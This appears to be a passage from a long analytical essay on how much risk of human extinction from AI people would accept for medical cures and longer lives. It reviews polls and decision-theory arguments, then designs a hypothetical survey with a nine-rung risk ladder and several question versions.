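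He allows some risks of this kind. He says the first vaccination had a minute chance of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he agrees with Aaronson that a world that never tried to build AI would be depressing. But the Kelly rule can't be used to decide how large these risks may be. Read literally, it forbids any chance of losing everything, because it maximizes long-run growth and a gambler with no money can never grow rich again. He needs another argument to choose between a limit of 2% and one of 0.002%.

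The rule also suits a species better than a person. A gambler who doesn't bet keeps her $1,000, but a person who refuses every risky operation still dies eventually. It may therefore be sensible for an 80-year-old to risk all her remaining years on such an operation. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, so it can turn down a bet now and may get better odds later, although many people now alive would die in the meantime.

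### What extinction adds to one's own death

A patient who dies during an operation leaves other people behind, but extinction would also kill her children, her colleagues and billions of strangers. The losses would be permanent because nobody would be left to have children or to use and add to what earlier people had built.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. Participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering.

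People may not think of the lost future unless someone reminds them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a comparison adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. They were then asked whether the difference between no deaths and 80% was greater than the difference between 80% and 100%. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths should say yes, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should say no, because only the last 20% of deaths end that future.

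Only 23% chose the second difference. The share rose to 50% when participants were told that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, and to 77% when they were told that this future would be very long and much better than today. In an American sample, the shares were 19%, 39% and 67%. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, 47% of the British participants chose the second difference, which suggests that sympathy for the victims had kept attention on the immediate deaths. The American share rose only to 29% in that version, and Schubert and colleagues could not rule out that the rise was due to chance.

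An invented example shows how different losses affect a personal limit in different ways. A woman with a chronic illness would accept up to a 10% risk of death for a cure. If her life after the cure is worth 100 to her, her life now is worth 90. AI then offers cures to everyone, at some risk of extinction. She cares about each of her two daughters as much as herself, but they are healthy, so the cures would raise the value of each daughter's life only from 98 to 100. She cares about all the strangers in the world combined as much as herself, and the cures would raise the combined value of their lives from 93 to 100. Humanity's future and everything people have built are worth 1,000 to her, and the cures would not change that. As in the standard gamble, her limit is the total gain from the cures divided by the total value with them.

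| What she takes into account | Gain from the cures | Value with the cures | Highest risk she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own life | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Her daughters' lives too | 14 | 300 | 4.7% |
| Strangers' lives too | 21 | 400 | 5.3% |
| Humanity's future and what people have built too | 21 | 1,400 | 1.5% |

She can therefore accept a 10% risk to herself but only a 1.5% risk to everyone without contradicting herself. Her concern for strangers slightly raises the limit for everyone, because strangers would also gain from the cures. The largest reduction comes from the value she places on things that extinction would destroy and the cures would not improve.

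Other assumptions would change her final limit. If a tenth of people survived the catastrophe and eventually rebuilt everything, the limit would be almost 6%. If AI also removed a 2% chance that some other disaster would destroy humanity's future, as Aaronson hopes it might, the limit would be 2.9%. If she valued that future at 10,000 instead of 1,000, the limit would be 0.2%.

The example leaves out the grief the woman's two daughters would feel if only she died. Extinction would leave no one to mourn, which for some people makes dying together less bad than dying while others live on.

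### Do people mind more when many die at once?

Safety analysts often assumed that one accident killing 100 people is worse than 100 accidents killing one person each. They wrote the social cost of an accident with N deaths as N^α, with α greater than 1. If α is 1.5, 100 deaths in one accident count as much as 1,000 separate deaths. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that the evidence did not justify this formula or any other based only on the number of deaths, partly because people also treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. That reason does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to respond to the signal.

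Rheinberger and Treich (2017) reviewed this and later work in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. They called a person catastrophe averse if, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, she prefers the one with less spread between good and bad outcomes. Of the 19 results they list, three show catastrophe aversion, three are mixed, and 13 show the opposite preference.

Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the number of accidents that kill one person or the number that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

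An example from the economist Thomas Schelling shows why such a preference can make sense. A family of four has to fly, and one of the four available aircraft has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. Each person has a one-in-four chance of dying whether they fly together or on separate aircraft. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. Schelling thought they should fly together, which gives a three-in-four chance that they all live.

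Not all 13 results are good evidence about how people view deaths that happen together. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one person chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as accepting catastrophe, because equal doses make the death toll more variable. But the standard deviation is only 3.00 deaths, against 2.96 under the other plan, and participants were almost certainly choosing the fairer plan.

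Wording also strongly affects people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's question about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options were worded as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, 78% preferred the gamble.

The results on the other side have weaknesses too. Hubert and colleagues (1991) found strong catastrophe aversion, but among only 22 senior French officials, whose responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers. In the Japanese nuclear survey, another of the three exceptions, respondents seem to have ignored the probability of a disaster.

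A more recent experimental paper, *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (2025), adds to the evidence against aversion. Participants perceived the same risk as less severe when it affected a larger share of the group. Some people may take comfort in knowing that everyone else would be affected too.

Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and a formula fitted to small accidents can give absurd results for large ones. Rheinberger (2010) estimated that α was 0.84 in a road safety experiment with one to six deaths a year. At that value, an accident killing 300 people counts as much as about 120 separate deaths. Applied to 8.2 billion people, the formula makes extinction only as bad as 213 million separate deaths, a conclusion that an experiment with at most six deaths a year can't support. Humanity also survives all these accidents, so someone who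 prefers one large crash to many small ones could still think extinction far worse than the sum of its deaths.

### Why a planet cannot consent as a patient does

Informed consent gives a patient control over her own care. During the twentieth century, it replaced the assumption that "doctor knows best" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Informed Consent*). A surgeon can explain an operation to the patient, answer her questions and accept her refusal. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that medical practice typically involves only one patient, and calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

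Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain the difficulty. If everyone affected by a large project has a veto, almost no project can go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. Hansson thinks a procedure that denies some people a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

The Boston HIV survey shows that giving everyone a veto becomes unworkable even in small groups. In that survey, 18% of patients would accept no risk of death for a cure, so ten patients chosen at random would have only a 14% chance of unanimously accepting any risk. Among eight billion people, someone would certainly refuse. Young children and people not yet born could not give informed consent.

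A veto would also affect people who had not agreed to it. A patient who refuses surgery gives up only her own cure, but one person who blocked a safe and effective AI could deny cures to millions of others. Most people see a moral difference between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to save her from a disease she already has, so the two groups' claims are not equal. But a dying patient could reasonably object to a healthy stranger's veto.

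Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity, cars or the internet, which all caused enormous upheaval and were introduced without anyone's formal permission. He also asks what right anyone has to take generative AI away from the people who now use it. His examples show that societies do not normally require unanimous consent to a new technology. They are a less helpful guide to extinction risk, because people could regulate cars after seeing the harm they did, which would be impossible after extinction.

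Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit decisions on this scale. He still thinks AI companies need collective consent through democratic means, a point he also made against Bostrom. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met. Even such an election would bind only one country, while people in every other country would face the same risk without a vote.

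## What the public has been asked so far

At least one survey has asked people to weigh risk from AI against longer lives. University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians for the 2025 edition of their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

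No published poll seems to have asked people for the highest risk of extinction they would accept in return for cures or longer life alone. One website runs a mock global vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of bringing utopia, including cures for all diseases and lives as long as people want. But its visitors are not a representative sample of the public, and they can vote on only one level of risk. Other polls ask about the benefits or dangers of AI, but don't make people choose between gaining the benefits and avoiding the dangers.

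### What half of the Australians refused

For people with 40 years left to live, the break-even extinction probability for gaining another 20 is 33%. Half the respondents refused a 1% risk, even when the offer also included an end to climate change, so the median acceptable risk for this trade is about 1% at most. People accept more risk when only their own lives are at stake. In the Boston HIV survey, 73% said they would take a 1% chance of death for a cure.

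The question combined two benefits, 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change, but the result is still some evidence about attitudes to longer life. Anyone who refuses the bargain with both benefits should also refuse it with only the 20 years, unless she thinks solving climate change would be bad. The result is weaker evidence about attitudes to cures. Some people may care more about ending cancer than about adding years, and others may have pictured 20 extra years of frailty. Some may have refused because they did not believe AI could deliver either benefit.

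Noetel's article does not define "catastrophic", so it is also unclear what respondents thought they were refusing. The article mentions biological weapons and nuclear strikes, which could leave many people alive. If respondents imagined a disaster with survivors, they would presumably accept even less risk of extinction. The article reports answers at only one level of risk, so it doesn't show how many of the other half would accept a 2% or 20% risk.

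In another question, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Many people who care only about their own remaining years should agree. Suppose people have 40 years left, the AI would add 20 more, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Going ahead now adds 4.5 percentage points of risk, which reduces expected remaining life by about 2.7 years per person (0.045 × 60). Waiting reduces it by about 1.5 years (0.073 × 20), because 7.3% of people would die before the benefits came.

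Most respondents also supported a 50-year delay, which is much harder to justify this way. If even a third of people now alive died during the wait, the average loss would be 6.7 years of life per person. Perhaps respondents cared about later generations or did not expect AI to lengthen lives. Noetel's account of the question mentions no benefits that a delay would postpone, so respondents may not have thought about them.

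### As safe as an airliner

In the Australian survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) gives the same figure and dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, and the number of deaths at about 150 a year. He says that, based on expert forecasters' assessments, AI is at least 4,000 times riskier, which would mean about 600,000 expected deaths a year.

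The aviation standard is very strict when applied to extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, 150 expected deaths a year corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 55 million. A single 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, which flying would take roughly 550,000 years to cause at its present rate.

But only half of the sample refused a 1% risk of catastrophe when the question offered benefits. If everyone else accepted it, at least 44% of respondents both wanted AI to be as safe as flying and were willing to take that risk. People who ask for airline safety probably mean that AI should be very safe, without having a specific number in mind, so their answer is a poor guide to the risk they would accept in exchange for benefits.

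Noetel uses these results to argue for regulating AI. He writes that even the lowest expert estimate of catastrophic risk, 2%, far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The aviation answers easily support that claim, but answers to the other question support a weaker one, that about half the public or more would refuse a 2% risk even for large benefits.

### Longer life, at no risk

Many Americans say they want much longer lives when the question mentions no danger. In early 2025 a blogger paid an online polling service to ask people whether they would choose to "live forever in perfect health and youth", with the freedom to change their minds later. Of those asked, 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were unsure. The poll was informal. Its respondents answer questions online for small rewards, and the blogger did not name the polling service.

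Support fell when the question was about humanity's priorities instead of a personal choice. 35% of respondents said that developing technology to greatly extend healthy life should be a top priority, and another 35% said it should not. In another version of the original question, the blogger told people to assume that overpopulation and inequality had been solved. The answers hardly changed, although those were two of the main worries people had mentioned.

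In *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, McKeever (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 US adults that National Geographic commissioned to accompany a cover story on longevity research. Here too, the answers depend on the wording of the question. Of those surveyed, 61% would pause their biological age if they could, but only 9% see ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. Another question found that 41% thought treatments that would let people live past 150 would benefit society.

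Most of these respondents (64%) would take a shorter life free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with frailty. More people in the Australian survey might therefore have accepted the 1% risk if the question had specified 20 healthy years.

The National Geographic survey also asked what people would give up for ten more healthy years from a safe, approved treatment. A third would give up alcohol, 18% air travel, 15% their favourite food and 9% their relationship. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing. People probably ticked the few sacrifices that appealed to them and ignored the size of the reward, because some of the answers would be very strange if taken literally. If someone with 40 years left refuses to give up her favourite food for another ten, she must value a year without it at less than four-fifths of a year with it.

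None of those sacrifices was a risk of death. When told of dangers such as cancer from the new treatments, 48% of respondents wanted clinical trials to proceed only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly. Even these dangers would mainly affect people who chose to take part.

### Cures as a hope for AI

Anthropic (2026), which sells AI, commissioned the largest of the polls from YouGov, which surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents chose their top three from a list of 17 hopes for AI. The most common choices were curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48%) and helping people with disabilities (36%).

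If people had chosen at random, about 18% would have picked each hope, so the result is strong evidence that cures are popular. But respondents did not have to accept any risk in exchange for the hopes they chose. The 48% who chose cures may include people who would risk a great deal for one, people who would risk nothing, and people who doubt that AI will ever produce one. The other 52% may also want cures but want three other things more.

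Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that people have hopes for AI, though it also published less flattering results. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Such distrust could affect how people answer a question that weighs extinction risk against longer lives, because someone who doesn't trust the companies may not believe the probabilities they quote or expect to get the cures.

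### Is extinction likely?

Most polls about extinction ask people for a forecast. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of US registered voters think AI will probably cause human extinction. In Australia, Roy Morgan (2025) found that 25% think AI presents a risk of extinction within two decades, up from 20% in 2023. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), almost half of participants agreed that extinction was likely. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned about the possibility of extinction.

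| Source | Who answered, and when | What they said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | 1,413 Australian adults, October 2025 | It presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades | 25% |
| The Argument | 3,008 US registered voters, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of it | 27% |
| YouGov, cited by the Future of Life Institute | US adults, March 2025 | They are concerned that it could end the human race | 37% |
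| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* | Participants in a 2023 survey | It is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% |

The Roy Morgan question got the least agreement, although it should have got the most, because anyone who thinks extinction is likely must also think there is a risk of it. The two-decade limit may explain part of this, and the polls covered different populations. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, which may have raised the 2023 figure. The difference between 47.9% in 2023 and 27% in 2026 is therefore not good evidence that fear of extinction has fallen.

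The Argument also found that only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI. This second group may still care about AI, although the headline says they "don't care". They may put prices or health care first, or think that politicians can do nothing about AI. The figures imply that only about a third of the voters who did list AI thought extinction likely, so most of them had other reasons for listing it.

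*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a slider from 0% to 100% for the likelihood that AI leads to extinction in the next decade or two. The slider moves in steps of one percentage point, so someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 has to choose between zero and ten times her estimate. A second slider is for how much extinction would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Neither question measures what chance of extinction people think would be worth taking, and a more precise forecast wouldn't measure that either.

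Surveys also cannot give a trade-off rate if people rate risks and benefits separately. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 participants rated the risk and the benefit of many possible AI developments. They rated AI that humans can no longer control as high in risk and low in benefit, but they never had to accept more risk to get more benefit.

### Support for a pause depends on the alternative

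The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it is proven safe and controllable. The same share wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

One respondent could take "proven safe" to mean a 1-in-a-million risk, and another could take it to mean a 2% risk, which is the most Aaronson would personally accept in a different bargain. The first figure also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it under certain conditions. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, and it gave participants short descriptions of advanced AI before asking for their views. Those descriptions may have influenced people who had never thought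 about the subject.

In Anthropic's survey a few weeks later, only 27% of respondents put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways to make sure that AI serves humanity. Although this makes a slowdown look much less popular, it is compatible with the earlier result, because someone can support a pause while thinking that three other measures would do more good.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for an AI ban depends heavily on the alternative. Its pollsters asked 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. Support could be higher or lower if the alternative were a cure for cancer with a stated risk of extinction, but the report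 includes no such choice.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Respondents came from opt-in online panels, and an AI policy group sponsored the survey. The statement also omits what people would lose by waiting, which is a bigger problem for studying the trade-off.

### Two people with the same answers

The blogger who asked about living forever also found that 75% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI was a bad idea, and 6% thought it a good one. If both polls represent the same public, at least 41% of people would like to live forever and also oppose building superintelligence. Even combined, the polls don't show whether these people would still oppose it if it were their only way to live longer.

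Anna, an imagined respondent, thinks the present risk of extinction from AI is 15% and would accept a risk of up to 5% in exchange for cures and a much longer life. Ben, also imagined, thinks the risk is only 1% but would not accept any risk, whatever the benefits.

| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Would you live forever in perfect health? | Yes | Yes |
| Is curing disease one of your top three hopes for AI? | Yes | Yes |
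| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | No | No |
| Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe? | Yes | Yes |
| Would you go ahead for cures and longer life if the risk were 2%? | Yes | No |

Anna and Ben give the same answers to the first four questions, which resemble ones that pollsters have asked. Both support waiting, Anna because the risk she expects is above her limit and Ben because he would oppose the AI at any risk above zero. If new research convinced them both that the risk was 2%, Anna would drop her opposition and Ben would become more worried.

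Anna and Ben would answer the Australian question differently, because Anna would accept a 1% risk for 20 more years and Ben would not. But someone who would accept a 50% risk would give the same answer as Anna.

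## Designing a survey that poses the whole trade

A survey has to offer people several levels of risk to distinguish Anna from someone who would accept a 50% risk. It also has to specify what they would get in return and what would happen if they refused. The questionnaire described here is an untested illustration, but most of its parts come from existing surveys on other subjects.

### The cures, the catastrophe and the alternative

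Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, recommend that a questionnaire describe the present situation, the proposed change and how that change would come about. It should specify when the change happens and whom it affects, and avoid vague words such as "high" and "low". The main version of the question could read:

> Suppose the world could use a new AI system to develop medical treatments. They would cure nearly all cancers, heart disease and strokes, and slow the other diseases of old age. Everyone in the world would get them free, starting a year from now. People would live 5 years longer on average, in good health.
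>
> There is also a chance that the system would kill everyone in the world, quickly and without pain, during its first year. If that did not happen in the first year, it would never happen.
>
> If the world does not use the system, medicine will carry on much as it does now, and nobody alive today will ever get these treatments. All other dangers stay the same either way.
>
> Experts disagree about the real figures. For this question, please suppose that our figures are exactly right.
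>
> If the chance that everyone would die were 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), would you want the world to use the system? (Yes / No / Not sure)

Ending cancer, heart disease and stroke would add about five years of life. For someone with 40 years left, a five-year gain puts the break-even extinction probability at 11%. The question specifies how people would die because people consider a painful extinction worse than a painless one. The sentence about the first year keeps respondents from mistaking a one-off risk for an annual one. The question uses "would you want" to find out what respondents would accept, because "should the world" would prompt them to consider whether anyone has the right to decide.

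The third paragraph may matter most, because respondents who assume that the same cures would arrive safely ten years later are answering a different question from the one posed.

Johnston and colleagues warn that people also adjust the stated risks to fit their own beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may read "1 in 1,000" and imagine 1 in 10. Telling respondents to accept the figures will not stop everyone, so the survey should end by asking what chance they had in mind and what they think the real chance is. These questions come last because making a forecast first could influence the limit respondents give.

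### Nine levels of risk

After the first answer, the computer moves up or down a ladder of nine probabilities. For each probability, the table shows how many deaths it implies on average and how much extra life per person would offset the risk for people with 40 years left, if only years of life mattered.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Extra life that would offset it |
|---|---|---|
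| 1 in 1,000,000 (0.0001%) | 8,200 | 21 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) | 82,000 | 3.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 820,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 8.2 million | 15 days |
| 1 in 100 (1%) | 82 million | 5 months |
| 1 in 20 (5%) | 410 million | 2.1 years |
| 1 in 10 (10%) | 820 million | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 4 (25%) | 2.1 billion | 13 years |
| 1 in 2 (50%) | 4.1 billion | 40 years |

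Respondents should see only the first column, because seeing the expected deaths would encourage them to refuse, and seeing the minutes and days would encourage them to accept.

Suppose a woman says yes at 0.1%. The computer asks about 10% and she says no, then 1% and she says yes, then 5% and she says no, so her limit lies between 1% and 5%. The computer then shows her the whole ladder with her answers filled in and lets her correct them.

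The "not sure" option follows a method from Johnson and Finkel (2022), *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits*. They asked Americans to judge, on behalf of the nation, a hypothetical rule requiring collision warning devices in all cars. Half of the respondents read that the rule would cost $1 billion a year and said how many lives it would have to save. The other half read that it would save 100 lives a year and said how much it could cost. Each person gave one figure at which they would definitely support the rule and another at which they would definitely oppose it.

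The researchers took the geometric mean of the two figures as the respondent's tipping point. If she would support a $1 billion rule that saved 400 lives but oppose one that saved 100, her tipping point is 200 lives, or $5 million per life. In the AI survey, someone who says yes at 0.1%, is unsure at 1% and says no at 5% would have a tipping point of about 0.7%.

### How the ladder can steer the answer

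In the Greensboro survey on nerve disease, the opening question largely determined how much people would pay. The AI survey should therefore randomly assign respondents, in equal thirds, to a starting extinction risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. If the highest risk they accept differs by starting point, the researchers should publish all three sets of results, because an average would hide the differences.

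The number format can matter even more. The organisers of a forecasting tournament asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. When they asked for a percentage, the median answer was 2%. They later showed people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, though either the format or the examples could have caused the fall. These were forecasts, but a person's limit could be just as easy to move, since few people have thought about one.

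For this reason, each rung of the ladder shows the risk in both formats. A long list of tiny probabilities may also suggest that a sensible person would choose one of them. To test for this, half the respondents could see a shorter ladder that starts at 0.1%. Both ladders include 1%, so the share who accept that risk should be the same on each if the range has no effect.

The survey should also let respondents enter their own number for the highest risk they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event chose from probability bands, and the median answer was 40–60%. AI researchers who typed their own numbers in an earlier survey gave a median of 5% for a similar question. The paper lists the answer format as one possible reason for the difference, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably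 more worried than most. Asking the same people both ways would show how much the format matters.

### Six versions of the trade

The computer assigns each respondent at random to one of six versions. The last column gives the break-even probability for a respondent with 40 years left who cares only about her own years.

| Version | What the respondent reads | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
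| A. Own gamble | Only she gets the treatments, and only she might die | 11% |
| B. Separate deaths | Everyone gets the treatments, and each person runs a separate risk | 11% |
| C. Shared death | The main question, in which everyone lives or everyone dies | 11% |
| D. Delay | As C, but without the AI the same treatments would arrive safely in ten years | 0.8% |
| E. Cures for others | As C, but the treatments would not work for her | 0% |
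| F. Longer lives | As C, but people would live 20 years longer | 33% |

The first three versions give the respondent the same personal risk and the same personal benefit. Version A is close to a standard gamble. In version B she chooses for everyone, so a lower limit than in A could mean that she is more careful with other people's lives or doubts her right to decide for them.

B and C have the same number of expected deaths, but only C can end humanity. A lower limit in C would suggest that people care about humanity's survival beyond the deaths themselves. The limit could also be higher in C, because most people in the studies of accidents preferred one large accident to many small ones.

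The gap between a respondent's limits in versions C and D measures how much her answer depends on having no other route to the cures. Someone who gives the same limit in both may not have noticed the alternative, or may have a fixed limit whatever the benefit. Version E removes the respondent's own gain. If most people's limits barely fell in E, self-interest would be a poor explanation of their answers to C.

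With 500 people in each version, the difference between two versions in the share who accept a given risk would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The whole survey would need 3,000 respondents, and more to compare the starting points within each version. Each person could also answer a second version, but the main comparisons should use only first answers, because a second answer may depend on the first.

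### Does a bigger benefit raise the limit?

Comparing C with F tests whether respondents notice how many years they are offered. A person who values every added year equally and cares only about years of life should accept a risk of up to 33% for 20 added years and up to 11% for five, a ratio of three. If she also cares a great deal about humanity's future, both limits will be much lower, but the ratio should be closer to four. Someone who thinks the later years are worth less could reasonably give a smaller ratio. Equal limits in the two groups would suggest that people were reacting to the idea of a cure and ignoring the number of years.

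The ladder could miss a real difference here. Its lower rungs are a factor of ten apart, so a person's limit could triple without reaching the next rung. The researchers should therefore also compare the free-number answers.

The survey could also pose the trade in reverse, fixing the risk at 1% and asking how many extra years would make it worth taking. The direction of a question can matter a good deal. In Johnson and Finkel's second survey, the median value of a life was about $1 million when people started from the cost and $270,000 when they started from the lives saved. A limit that depends heavily on the direction of the question is weak guidance for policy.

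### Showing small chances and checking that people follow

Johnston and colleagues report that short tutorials and pictures of risks on ladders or grids have helped respondents, although researchers have not settled on a best method. The usual picture shows 100 people with one coloured in. It suits versions A and B, but for a shared risk it would wrongly suggest that one person in a hundred dies. Version C needs 100 small Earths with one blacked out. For the lowest rung, the screen could show a grid of 10,000 Earths, with a note that only one Earth in 100 such grids would be black.

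Before the main question, respondents should answer three easy ones:

- Which is more dangerous, a 1-in-100 chance or a 1-in-1,000 chance?
- If the catastrophe happens, how many people survive?
- If nothing goes wrong in the first year, what is the chance of a catastrophe in the second?

Anyone who gets one wrong reads the explanation again and tries again. As in the Greensboro survey, very few people should still fail after that.

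Attention checks can identify inattentive respondents, but passing them does not guarantee a meaningful answer. Johnson and Finkel hid instructions on how to answer inside two long questions, and about three-quarters of the 402 people in their second survey followed both. However, 18% of the sample passed both checks and gave answers that the researchers considered implausible.

Comparisons with familiar risks might help respondents but could also steer them. In Johnson and Finkel's first survey, people answered once, read comparisons with heart transplants and fighter-pilot ejector seats, and answered again. After the researchers removed inattentive respondents and extreme values, the mean value of a life was $1.7 million before the comparisons and $7.1 million afterwards. In the full sample, the first and second answers were almost uncorrelated. A few enormous values can hide a correlation,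 but the result is still worrying. The AI survey should give comparisons to a random half of respondents, and ask some people the main question again a few weeks later to see whether their limits have changed.

The survey needs testing before it is used. Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups, with more for an unfamiliar subject, and then a pilot survey. They also suggest one-to-one interviews on sensitive topics, where a group might influence what people say. Human extinction is surely both unfamiliar and sensitive, so this survey calls for the extra focus groups and the interviews.

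### What a refusal means

A respondent who rejects the trade when the risk is 1 in a million gives up five years of life to avoid a risk that would shorten her life by 21 minutes on average. She may have an excellent reason, but researchers can't tell from her answer what it is.

The survey about car safety shows that the value people give for a life can badly misrepresent their principles. Johnson and Finkel treated any value below $10,000 or above $1 billion per life as implausible, and 105 of the 402 people in their second survey gave one. Of these values, 95 were below $10,000 and only 10 were above $1 billion, although people who refuse to put a price on life might be expected to give enormous values. When asked to explain their answers, 21 people agreed that life is infinitely precious, and 17 of them had given one of the very low values.

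Seven of those 17 were given a fixed cost of $1 billion. To express a high value of life, they had to say that saving only a few lives would justify it, which is easy to get backwards. The other ten had to name a cost and named a tiny one, perhaps because they rejected the whole exercise. About half of the 105 gave no explanation.

The AI survey should therefore ask everyone who refuses the lowest rung for her main reason.

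| Main reason | How to record the answer |
|---|---|
| No benefit could justify any chance of ending humanity | Principled zero |
| Nobody has the right to take this risk for others | Objection to permission |
| I would accept a risk, but only one smaller than 1 in a million | Very low limit |
| I don't believe the cures would come, or I think the real risk is higher | Rejection of the scenario |
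| I don't trust AI companies, or I want to stop AI | Protest |
| I found the question confusing | Misunderstanding |

Respondents should first explain their refusal in their own words, because a list of reasons can suggest answers they wouldn't have given. The categories also overlap. For example, a respondent who thinks nobody should gamble with humanity may distrust AI companies for that reason.

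One more question would help to separate them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an asteroid will kill everyone next year, and that using the AI would remove this risk but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should now choose the AI. A respondent who still refuses may object to AI as such, reject the question, or believe that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. The last is a serious moral view, so a second refusal does not prove that the respondent is protesting.

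People who accept a 50% risk also need a follow-up question, because some may want the cures desperately while others may simply have clicked "yes" at every risk level. Asking only the people who refuse the trade to explain their answers would imply that only caution needs justifying.

### Ten answers and three headlines

Suppose ten people complete version C, and the survey records the highest risk that each accepts:

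| Person | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None (principled zero) |
| 2 | None (objection to permission) |
| 3 | None (does not believe in the cures) |
| 4 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1% |
| 8 | 1% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 50% |

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, (0.01% + 0.1%) ÷ 2 = 0.055%, or about 1 in 1,800. The ten answers add up to 62.11%, so the mean is 6.2%. Three of the ten people refuse every risk.

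Three newspapers could use the same ten answers correctly and report different results. One could report that the public would accept a 6% chance of extinction in exchange for cures, another that the typical person would accept less than 1 in 1,000, and a third that 30% would accept no risk at all.

The mean depends mostly on person 10. It falls to 1.3% without her, and would have been 11% if the ladder had gone up to 99% and she had accepted that. The median depends more on what the researchers do with the refusers. It rises to 0.1% if they leave out only person 3, who rejected the scenario, and to 1%, about 18 times the original figure, if they drop all three refusers as protests.

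The ladder also adds uncertainty, because a person's true limit could be anywhere between the highest risk she accepted and the next rung. If everyone's limit were at the next rung, the median would be 0.55% and the mean 13.6%.

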